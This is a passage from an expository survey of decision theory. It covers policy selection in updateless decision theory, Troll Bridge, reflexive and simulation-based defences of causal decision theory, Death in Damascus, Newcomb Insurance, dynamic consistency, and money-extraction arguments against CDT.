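2. Use the probabilities at that stage to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an act.
3. Run the inductor to a much later stage, n, and do what the policy prescribes for the beliefs it has reached.

The function f determines how early the agent chooses its policy. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent that will reason for a million steps chooses its policy after about twenty.

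If the digit of pi is too hard to calculate by stage f(n), the agent's beliefs at that stage don't settle whether it is even or odd, and a policy of paying looks best. The agent later calculates that the digit is even and pays. The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, as long as the agent picks its policy early enough for the predictor to work out the choice. The agent then chooses to one-box, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets the million even though it could later have calculated the forecast.

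Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", mainly because it includes no rule for choosing f. If f(n) is too late, the agent will already know the digit and will refuse. If it is too early, the agent will choose a policy while its beliefs are still chaotic. The successes are also long-run results, and the earlier f(n) is, the longer the agent takes to reach sensible policies.

One reader suggests adding a stage, in which the agent uses its very early beliefs to decide how to use somewhat later ones, and then uses those later beliefs to choose the policy. Soto replies that this gives more protection against learning too much but bases more decisions on the very early beliefs, so the trade-off remains. An agent could avoid the trade-off only if it already knew which information to use, and it could know that only by luck or by having thought about everything first.

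Some problems seem to defeat the method whatever the choice of f. In Troll Bridge, the agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. It occasionally tries a policy at random to learn what happens, and if it crosses on one of those occasions, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. It should cross whenever it isn't experimenting. But it can reason as follows. Suppose I could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Then I would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on it stays put. Choosing a policy earlier only delays this, because f(n) grows with n and the agent eventually finds the proof.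 abramdemski presents the argument as a sketch, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubts in the comments that it works.

The agent is also stuck with whatever policy it picked. A clever policy might have the agent look for better policies and imitate them, but nothing guarantees that an agent will pick a clever one using beliefs formed so early. Demski is more pessimistic in the later *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Thinking for longer is itself a kind of updating, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. Those beliefs would at least need to reflect how poor they are, so that the agent could choose to wait. Demski still thinks it worthwhile to be updateless about facts like the coin, but doubts that it makes sense for mathematics, and is uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

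A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that difference and proposes that agents update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent pays when a coin lands tails but refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit of pi. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the commenter is willing to lose money in the rare problems that depend on a mathematical fact. Soto replies that the two kinds of information can't be sharply separated.

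Even with a sharp line between the prior and observations, what the agent does would depend on what its makers put in the prior. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the predictor publishes the result in a code that the agent can break by calculation alone. If the agent first sees the coded message after its makers have finished building it, the message is an observation. The agent's prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so it pays. If its makers included the message in the prior, the agent can work out from the prior alone that the coin landed tails, so it refuses to pay.

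## Whether the choice itself comes before the prediction

A CDT agent takes both boxes on Wednesday because nothing it does then can affect Tuesday's forecast. Some philosophers keep CDT but argue that the agent's choosing already influences the forecast, so the agent can get the million without a contract, a resolution or a new decision rule.

### The state of mind behind the act

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2011), argues that causal decision theorists should one-box in Newcomb's problem and drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. An ordinary decision model includes the effects of the agent's act but not its causes, because the agent is using the model to choose the act. Spohn's "reflexive" model adds the causes. The agent also represents its own decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead it to act. In Newcomb's problem, the causal graph then has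 these arrows:

- from the decision situation to the act
- from the decision situation to the prediction
- from the act and the prediction to the payoff

On Tuesday the predictor reads the state that will produce Wednesday's act, so the agent can compare decision situations instead of acts alone. CDT ranks a state that leads to one-boxing far above one that leads to two-boxing, because the state causes the prediction. In the toxin puzzle, the intention to drink similarly causes both the payment and the drinking.

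Burgess also traced the prediction and the choice to a common cause, but concluded that an agent that hadn't committed itself before the predictor examined it should take both boxes. Burgess held that the common cause is already in the past by Wednesday, while Spohn held that the agent settles it by deciding.

As Neal reads the argument, the agent decides before the prediction is made, even if they first hear of the problem afterwards, because thinking about the problem only reveals a view they already held without knowing it. Neal objects that this contradicts common sense, since people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

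One could reply that a good predictor will have allowed for any reconsidering that Tuesday's state would lead to. But a causal decision theorist can then deny, as with policy-based CDT, that Wednesday's deliberation influenced that state. And if something new on Wednesday changes the person's mind, Tuesday's state wasn't the full cause of the act.

The graph fits better if the predictor examines the person very late. Neal mentions a proposal by the philosopher Peter Slezak to use brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. The decision would then begin before the prediction, and CDT could recommend one-boxing. Neal dismisses the proposal because Newcomb's problem is supposed to leave ample time for thought after the predictor has filled the boxes.

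Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with a causal model that also includes non-causal knowledge and, like Spohn, concludes in favor of one-boxing. A strict causal decision theorist will ask whether such a model still measures only what the act causes.

### Predicting from birthplace, height and coursework

Neal thinks the debate has gone on so long because people don't discuss the problem in concrete terms. One could build a predictor without advanced technology by sorting people into groups based on facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then finding out how often each group one-boxes.

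Always forecasting the more common choice in a group would usually make the predictor better at recognising one kind of person than the other. In one of Neal's examples, it would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To even this out, the predictor makes some of its forecasts at random. Let w be a group's share of the population, q the share of its members who one-box, and p the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. Its accuracy R is the same for both kinds of people when

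R = Σ p q w / Σ q w = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q) w / Σ (1 − q) w

where each sum runs over the groups. In the example, the highest accuracy it can reach this way is 77%, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing. The average winnings are then:

| | Share of people | Share who one-box | Chance of a full box | Average one-boxer | Average two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
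| Group 2 | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31.1% | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Within each group, two-boxers earn $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer overall only because 73% of them belong to group 2, where the box is always full.

Collecting the data would take some deceit. People may not do with real money what they say they would do, so the predictor has to watch a sample of people make real choices. It first has to convince them, perhaps with bribed witnesses, that it already has a certain accuracy. It repeats this with different claimed accuracies until one matches the accuracy it can achieve.

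A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that this could work. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them one-boxed. The program didn't exist, but the researchers found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

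Participants also mustn't know both which group they belong to and how the predictor treats it. If they do, their choice gives them no new evidence about the box, and EDT recommends two-boxing as well. Neal finds this mistake in a story that mocks two-boxers. A philosophy student takes both boxes and gets just $1,000, but the predictor had asked her only whether she studied philosophy. Her classmates openly scoff at one-boxers, so she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty.

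### Why two boxes against a statistical predictor

Neal argues for two-boxing in this setting by first changing the smoking lesion problem so that the lesion affects which decision rule people find convincing, not how much they want to smoke. You can't tell from a craving whether you have the lesion, so deciding to smoke is evidence that you do, but Neal thinks you should still smoke because it does no harm.

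He then describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people one-box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of people one-box, but have no idea which, and you consider yourself typical. Choosing one box then makes you 80% confident that the boxes are full, so EDT recommends it. But everyone's box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't support one-boxing.

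The step back to the ordinary problem is more contentious, because one-boxers there do end up richer on average. Neal discusses a case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene and you can take a test for it. The argument is that you would take both boxes whichever variant the test showed, so you should also take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that before the test your act is evidence of what is in the box, but after the test it no longer is, so different choices can be right at the two times. That reply is consistent, but in the table above it means giving up $1,000 for evidence that you belong to the luckier group.

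Binding oneself on Monday would not help against a predictor like this, as with the forecast from DNA, because it doesn't change anyone's height or birthplace. An agent might still change some of the traits the predictor uses, for example by avoiding philosophy courses. That could earn the agent a lot of money, but because of avoiding the course, not because of resolving to one-box.

### When the agent may be the copy

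Neal argues that a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time couldn't rely on which groups people belong to. A person's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes back while they deliberate, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure the person's brain in great detail and simulate their thoughts and the room they are sitting in.

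Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. The simulated person would then be conscious, and someone deliberating about the boxes couldn't tell whether they were the original or the copy. This matters to CDT because the copy chooses before the predictor fills the boxes, and its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

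Let s be your credence that you are the copy, and suppose you care about the real person's winnings. If you are the copy, one-boxing gains the real person $1,000,000. If you are the original, it costs you $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which means that s must exceed 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Neal sets s at one half, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. EDT puts the difference at almost $999,000 when the predictor is nearly perfect. CDT's figure is half as large because it counts only what one decision-maker causes, and there are two of them.

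The copy will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, so it never gets to spend the money. If it doesn't care about the original, you should choose as if you were the original, and CDT recommends two-boxing again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the copy has nearly the same thoughts as the original and can't be sure it is a copy. A little concern is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. If s is one half, the copy only has to value a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent.

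Neal also doubts that complete indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. But someone could care about a future self because it continues their own life, and the original doesn't continue the copy's life. A strictly selfish CDT agent would still two-box, and so would its copy, leaving the agent with $1,000.

CDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works, not on how accurate it is. Neal mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an excellent simulation. If this happens 30% of the time, the copy's choice to one-box raises the chance of a full box from 30% to 70%, which is worth $400,000, and CDT recommends one-boxing when s exceeds 1/401. Against a statistical predictor with the same 70% accuracy, CDT recommends two-boxing.

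Neal would also treat an unconscious simulation like a statistical predictor. On this view, the right choice could differ between two predictors with identical records, depending on the answer to a disputed question about consciousness.

The argument also applies when both boxes are transparent and the agent sees their contents before choosing. A predictor that works by simulation has to show the copy a full box, so an agent that sees the million may be the copy, and under CDT it leaves the $1,000. An agent that sees an empty box knows it is the original and takes both. This policy has the highest average payoff, but a CDT agent would not follow it if it were always sure it was the original.

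In counterfactual mugging, suppose the predictor simulates the request only when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears "tails" could then be either the original after tails or the simulated copy after heads. If it finds these equally likely, paying is worth $4,950, the same figure that UDT calculates from the prior. But this agent pays because it doubts that the coin landed tails. The argument doesn't work when a digit of pi replaces the coin, because an agent that trusts its calculation that the digit is even can rule out being a copy in an odd-digit world.

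### Believing that one might be the prediction

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach works for every problem with a predictor, that is, whether there are always reasonable beliefs about who one is that make CDT agree with the policy EDT ranks best beforehand.

A predictor that is 75% accurate could work by tossing a coin, then filling the box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. "Halfers" give the two coin results equal credence and split the tails half equally between the original and the copy, so their credence in being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" assign credence in proportion to the expected number of copies in each position, so their credence is 1/3.

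With the usual prizes, a CDT agent one-boxes whether it is a thirder or a halfer. If the opaque box can hold only $2,500, one-boxing is still the better policy, averaging $1,875 while two-boxing averages $1,625. The thirder compares 1/3 × $2,500 with 2/3 × $1,000 and one-boxes, but the halfer compares 1/4 × $2,500 with 3/4 × $1,000 and two-boxes. The thirder chooses the better policy because each decision-maker counts only what its own act causes, so its beliefs have to reflect how many decision-makers there are.

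Cooper and colleagues generalise this with a dependence function, which gives the predictor's behaviour for each policy the agent might have, including policies that randomise. For certain polynomial dependence functions, but no others, one can reproduce that behaviour exactly by drawing several acts from the agent's policy and applying a rule to them. One can then replace the predictor with one simulation for each act drawn and use thirding.

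Their more general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, needs no simulations. The agent gives some credence to *being* the predictor's forecast, with a weight that reflects how strongly the forecast responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They prove that if the dependence function is differentiable (roughly, it has no jumps or corners), the best policy is always ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else.

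Other policies can be ratifiable too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that makes her forget her first decision and has to decide twice. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea therefore gives herself a 6/7 chance of being one of the six simulations. Three policies are ratifiable:

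| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best one available to Dorothea, and the middle one is the worst. If an agent with these beliefs expects to follow the worst policy, CDT gives it no reason to switch. Dorothea needs some other way to settle on the best policy, such as choosing a plan beforehand.

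The required beliefs can also be strange. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear differently coloured shoes, each can see which twin she is, but she must still give some credence to being the other. Cooper and colleagues suggest an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does.

They also leave open how the dependence comes about, so the method would apply to a forecast made from DNA, and apparently even to the smoking lesion if the lesion's presence is correlated with the agent's policy. An agent would then refrain from smoking because it might *be* the lesion, whereas most causal decision theorists would rather smoke. An agent that gives credence only to being an actual simulation still two-boxes against predictors that use DNA or statistics.

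### Where no such belief is enough

Cooper and colleagues prove that the approach fails for some dependence functions with jumps. In their example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose the agent expects to follow the policy of not drinking. If it is the demon's forecast, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking gains 1. So CDT recommends drinking as long as the agent thinks there is any chance that it is the real one. If the agent had bound itself before the demon's prediction to never drink, it would be sure of getting 0.

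The approach can also fail when the agent and its copy can't randomise independently. Suppose an agent can buy one of two boxes for $1, or buy neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't buy, or in a random box if the copy buys neither. If the agent and the copy can toss separate coins, buying a box at random earns $0.50 on average. If they always act alike, any box the agent buys is empty, so the best policy is to buy neither.

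But an agent that expects to take neither box will think that, if it is the original, each box has an even chance of holding $3, so paying $1 for one gives an expected gain of $0.50. If it is the copy, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the original to buy nothing. So it pays for a box, its copy does the same, and the box is empty.

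## Problems in which commitment fails or does harm

An agent can protect itself from the demon with the wine by committing never to drink, but commitment gives no such protection in Death in Damascus, where a man chooses a city after Death has predicted his choice. In Gibbard and Harper's original version, a traveller in Damascus learns that his appointment with Death is tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if Death is in the same city.

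*Cheating Death in Damascus* supplies numbers. The traveller values his life at $1,000, staying is free, fleeing costs $1, and Death's predictions are perfect. If p is the traveller's probability that he will stay, it is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus, so CDT gives these values:

- Staying: (1 − p) × $1,000
- Fleeing: p × $1,000 − $1

A traveller who starts out 90% sure of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. That inclines him to flee, but this is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive. He keeps adjusting until the two values are equal, which happens when his probability of staying is 0.5005. If he then picks a city with those probabilities, he has almost an even chance of paying $1 to travel to Aleppo and dying there, and otherwise he dies at home.

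In Death in Damascus, binding himself to a city doesn't save the man, because Death foresees that too. At most, he can bind himself to stay and avoid the fare, which saves him about 50 cents on average.

### Curing indecision and improving the odds

A coin helps the traveller much more. In a variant by Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he will buy it but not how it will land. Without the coin he is certain to die. If he buys it and uses it to choose where to go, he has a 50% chance of survival, worth $499 after paying for the coin.

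CDT recommends against buying the coin. The values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more, which is higher than the $499 value of buying the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats this as a serious failure of CDT, though it allows that some other version of the theory might recommend buying the coin.

In a variant by the philosopher Reed Richter, which Meacham discusses, indecision does harm. The traveller is between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall. He decides again at each step. If he is still outside at nightfall, Death's jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in town. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wastes four hours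 like this before running for the nearest city, even though he could have foreseen it all.

Meacham supposes that any step may set off further involuntary steps in random directions, so each step towards a city makes it more likely that the agent ends up there. Without this assumption, one might doubt that a few steps are evidence of anything if he knows he will turn back.

A traveller who can bind himself to one city goes there without wavering, but he is still almost certain to meet Death the next day. Binding, if it changes anything, makes a person easier to predict, and Death finds the traveller by predicting where he will go. Choosing by coin toss improves his odds because Death can't foresee how the coin will land.

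Gibbard and Harper weren't troubled by the indecision, writing that "the strangeness lies in the cases" and not in CDT. That seems fair when the traveller chooses only once, since he has to go somewhere and no city looks safe. It is less convincing about the four hours in the desert, because he would have avoided them by following any rule that picked a city and kept to it.

### Betting on the predictor

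Separate choices can also lead to a bad overall result without any indecision. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* presents Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which has two stages. The agent first faces Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. Before anyone opens the box, the agent must also bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

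| Plan | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated CDT agent works backwards from the bet, where "right" is better as long as the predictor is more than 75% accurate. In the first stage, the agent therefore chooses between only the two plans that bet "right". One-boxing is better if the agent thinks a one-boxing forecast is more likely than not, and two-boxing is better otherwise. Once the agent settles on either choice, it will expect the predictor to have foreseen it, so that choice will still look better.

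Both plans that involve betting "right" are dominated. Two-boxing and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting "right" in both columns. One-boxing and betting "wrong" likewise pays $50 more than two-boxing and betting "right".

Ahmed uses this against the dominance argument for two-boxing. If it is irrational to choose an act when you know that another would have paid more, it should also be irrational to choose a sequence of acts when you know that another sequence would have paid more. The blog post replies that the dominance argument is about making the most of your present situation, and that you have no more control now over your later acts than over another person's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

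The reply looks stronger when the two plans' usual payoffs are compared. The dominating plan is to two-box and bet "wrong", but the predictor nearly always foresees two-boxing, so an agent that follows this plan usually loses $25. The dominated plan of one-boxing and betting "right", which EDT recommends at both stages, usually earns $125.

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes a harsher version in which the agent can lose for certain. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and a $50 debt if it forecast two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent initially thinks the two forecasts are equally likely.

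| Plan | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | CDT's value at the start | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 | −$25 | $55 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 | $35 | −$45 |

The agent knows that it will bet "right", so it compares −$25 with −$15 and takes both boxes. It is certain to lose $15, although another plan would have guaranteed a gain of $25. Spencer rejects CDT but doesn't consider this result an objection to it. The agent before its first choice and the agent after that choice are like two players who want the same total but assign different probabilities to the forecast. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer thinks that each of them chooses rationally.

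The ability to commit in advance would make this agent poorer. If it could fix both choices at the start, after the forecast was made, CDT would favour two-boxing and betting "wrong", which it values at $35. Agents who do this lose $45 on average, compared with $15 when they choose one stage at a time.

### When the power to bind is bad news

That result relies on the agent's even-handed starting beliefs, which it ought to revise once it notices what it is about to do. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, finds a case in which more control does harm even to an agent that makes such revisions. It is Newcomb Insurance with one more option in the first stage, which is to toss a fair coin and let it decide how many boxes to take. The predictor foresees whether the agent will toss the coin, but not how it will land. This adds two plans to the original table:

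| Plan | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

When the agent makes its two choices separately, one-boxing is ratifiable. An agent that has decided to one-box expects to bet "right" afterwards and get $125, while two-boxing would get it only $25. Two other choices are also ratifiable but worth less, so the form of CDT that Schwarz favours recommends one-boxing, and the agent gets $125.

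If the agent chooses a whole plan at once, one-boxing and betting "right" is no longer stable. An agent sure it would do this would also be sure that the box was full, so it would rather switch to two-boxing and betting "wrong", for $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". The predictor has to guess what a coin-tosser will do, so that plan is worth $75 on average.

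| | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | $125 | −$75 | 100% | $125 |
| One choice of plan | $125 | $25 | 50% | $75 |

For any given contents of the box, the agent that chooses a whole plan does at least as well as one with less control. But it is less likely to find the box full, and it loses more from this than it gains from the extra control. The predictor only forecasts how many boxes the agent will take, whereas the demon in Newcomb's Revenge sets out to punish. An agent with control over both choices can't settle on the number that would lead the predictor to fill the box.

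Schwarz concludes that an agent able to bind its later bet shouldn't use that ability. A CDT agent would find this advice hard to follow, because just having the ability stops it from settling on one-boxing. If it decides to one-box and leave the bet open, it becomes confident that the box is full, and then it sees that binding itself to two-box and bet "wrong" would pay $50 more.

### Which plans an agent can carry out

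Schwarz considers several principles of dynamic consistency for agents that keep their goals and learn nothing surprising on the way. A plan is *choosable* if it would be a rational choice for an agent that could choose among whole plans, and *implementable* if the agent could rationally do what it says at each step. The principles are:

- **DC1:** A choosable plan is implementable.
- **DC2:** If a plan has the highest expected utility, each of its acts has the highest expected utility after the earlier ones.
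- **DC3:** If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it stays choosable after the agent has carried out the earlier parts.
- **DC4:** If a plan has the highest expected utility given that the agent will follow it, then so does each of its acts when its turn comes.

Schwarz rejects DC2 for any form of CDT. The plan to two-box and bet "wrong" has the highest expected utility for someone who believes they will one-box. Once they have taken two boxes, they no longer believe they will one-box, so the plan no longer appeals to them.

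Whether the others hold depends on the version of CDT. *Permissive* CDT lets an agent choose any stable option. *Best-equilibrium* CDT, which Schwarz prefers, allows only the best of the stable options. The coin version of Newcomb Insurance shows that best-equilibrium CDT violates DC1. Permissive CDT avoids this violation because it also allows the agent to toss the coin and then bet "wrong".

Permissive CDT also satisfies DC3. Changing a later act can't causally change an earlier one, so a plan that beats every alternative also beats the alternatives that begin the same way. Best-equilibrium CDT fails DC3 in a problem with two buttons, which the agent may press one after the other. An infallible predictor has forecast which buttons the agent will press. If it forecast only the first, pressing neither pays $15 and any other choice pays $12. After any other forecast, pressing both pays $10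 and any other choice pays nothing.

At the start, the only stable plan is to press both buttons for $10. Pressing only the first isn't stable, because an agent sure of doing that would rather press neither and get $15. Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer press neither, so leaving the second button alone becomes stable and pays $12. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore abandons the plan and gets $2 more than an agent bound to it.

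Schwarz found DC4 plausible but could prove it only with extra assumptions, including that the agent always knows what its later self would do. Schwarz then gave a counterexample in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*. Behind the left door is a box containing $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and the agent may take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two the agent would pick and put $10 in it. The agent has no idea which it would pick, so it values "right door, black box" and "right door, white box" at $5 each. Going left for $7 therefore looks like the best plan. But if the agent simply went through the right door, it would almost certainly pick the box with $10 in it.

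Schwarz suggests also counting vague plans, such as "go right", as options. This fix works, but it shows that more detailed planning isn't always better. An agent that committed itself to the black box in advance would lose half the value of going right, unless the psychologist had predicted the commitment.

### Paying to avoid an offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who makes money from CDT agents by offering two boxes for $1 each, in a version of the problem that the agent and its copy faced. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

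Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing money, so buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and EDT recommends buying nothing. CDT recommends buying a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. CDT therefore assigns buying at least one of the boxes an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more. As soon as they have paid, a buyer who follows CDT agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

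In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she won't make the offer at all. A buyer can refuse both offers and lose nothing. But a CDT buyer knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, at an average loss of $0.25, so it pays the $0.20 and guarantees itself a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

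The buyer's willingness to pay on Monday to bind itself is surprising, because in Newcomb's problem a CDT agent has no reason to do so once the predictor has made its forecast. But on Monday the CDT buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict, and sees that it will probably go badly.

A device that could only stop the buyer from buying would be worth up to $0.25 to it. A device that let the buyer commit on Monday to any course it liked would be useless, because the buyer would value a commitment to one of the boxes at $0.50 or more, commit to buying that box, and lose $0.25 on average.

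### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, although some causal decision theorists would deny that anyone could predict them well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box that she expects the buyer not to take. CDT then expects a net gain of at least $0.05 from one of the boxes, but the buyer loses about $0.05 on average. People are generally at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and has won 61% more rounds than it has lost. If the agent is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict its choice.

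In the basic case, the buyer could avoid the loss by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. But if the seller can see the buyer toss the coin, she can respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so CDT recommends against it, and the buyer goes back to choosing predictably.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On Schwarz's view, a choice is rational only if it still looks best when the agent makes it. Neither buying a box nor declining meets that condition, so the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, but could understand the view that there is no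 rational advice to give. If the agent knows that it will foolishly buy a box, it may as well pay the $0.20.

This means that CDT doesn't approve the purchase, but a predictable agent still has to do something on Tuesday. If the theory makes no recommendation, it doesn't forbid the purchase either. And if declining is better, the reason must come from outside the causal calculation, because that calculation always favours buying one of the boxes over declining.

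Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the reply that agents naturally see things differently at different times. They accept it for the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses causal control over the opaque box at a definite moment. No such loss occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday. The buyer learns nothing in between, and the only change is that a future act has become a present one.

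Schwarz compares such losses to the poverty of CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, using a case from Dmitri Gallow in which an agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. If the predictor predicted that the agent would keep its box, that box contains $0 and the next contains $100. If it predicted a swap, the agent's box contains a $100 debt and the next contains $0. Swapping gains $40 either way, so CDT recommends it, and CDT agents end up $60 down while EDT agents break even. Gallow calls this a tragedy of the commons among the agent's successive selves. Schwarz objects that such tragedies can't arise between agents who all care only about the total, and says that the predictor has given CDT agents worse boxes. Spencer's insurance case suggests that this objection is incomplete, because selves with the same goal can still work against each other if they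 assign different probabilities.

Others would amend CDT. Under what Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, the buyer does on Tuesday whatever it would have bound itself to do on Monday. It won't pay the $0.20, because refusing both offers is a better policy. But the policy it values most is to buy a box, so it loses $0.25 on average instead of $0.20 for certain.

Policy-CDT also makes choices depend on irrelevant earlier ones. Suppose an agent following policy-CDT decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent's brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the problem counts as starting on Thursday, the agent one-boxes, because on Thursday it would have committed to doing so. Without the peppermint decision, the problem would start on Saturday, after the scan, and the agent would two-box.

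A more promising amendment allows the buyer to have more than one set of probabilities. The buyer might consider one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by whichever set is worse for it. The buyer would then decline both boxes and have no reason to pay on Monday, but would still two-box in Newcomb's problem. The same rule would lead the traveller in Damascus to buy the coin, which is worth $499 wherever Death is. However, an agent who follows this rule may turn down both sides of a bet even though one of them must be favourable.

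### Two rooms

Spencer's own case against CDT rests on the Guaranteed Principle, according to which a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a given sum to one that forces a smaller sum. A decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and *forces* a sum if every option would yield it. Adding options to a decision shouldn't make it worse for someone who will choose well among them.

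The test case uses the Frustrater, a reliable predictor from an earlier paper by Spencer and Ian Wells. An envelope contains $40, and boxes A and B contain $100 between them. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, all $100 is in the other. If it predicted the envelope, each box holds $50. The expected values CDT assigns to the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the $40 envelope.

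Now the agent must choose between Room 1, where it gets $35, and Room 2, where it faces the Frustrater. The agent can guarantee itself $40 in Room 2, so the principle favours that room. But a CDT agent knows that it would take a box there and probably find it empty. If the Frustrater is nearly perfect, the agent values Room 2 at about $0 and picks Room 1. In a less extreme example of Spencer's, it values Room 2 at $26 and still picks Room 1.

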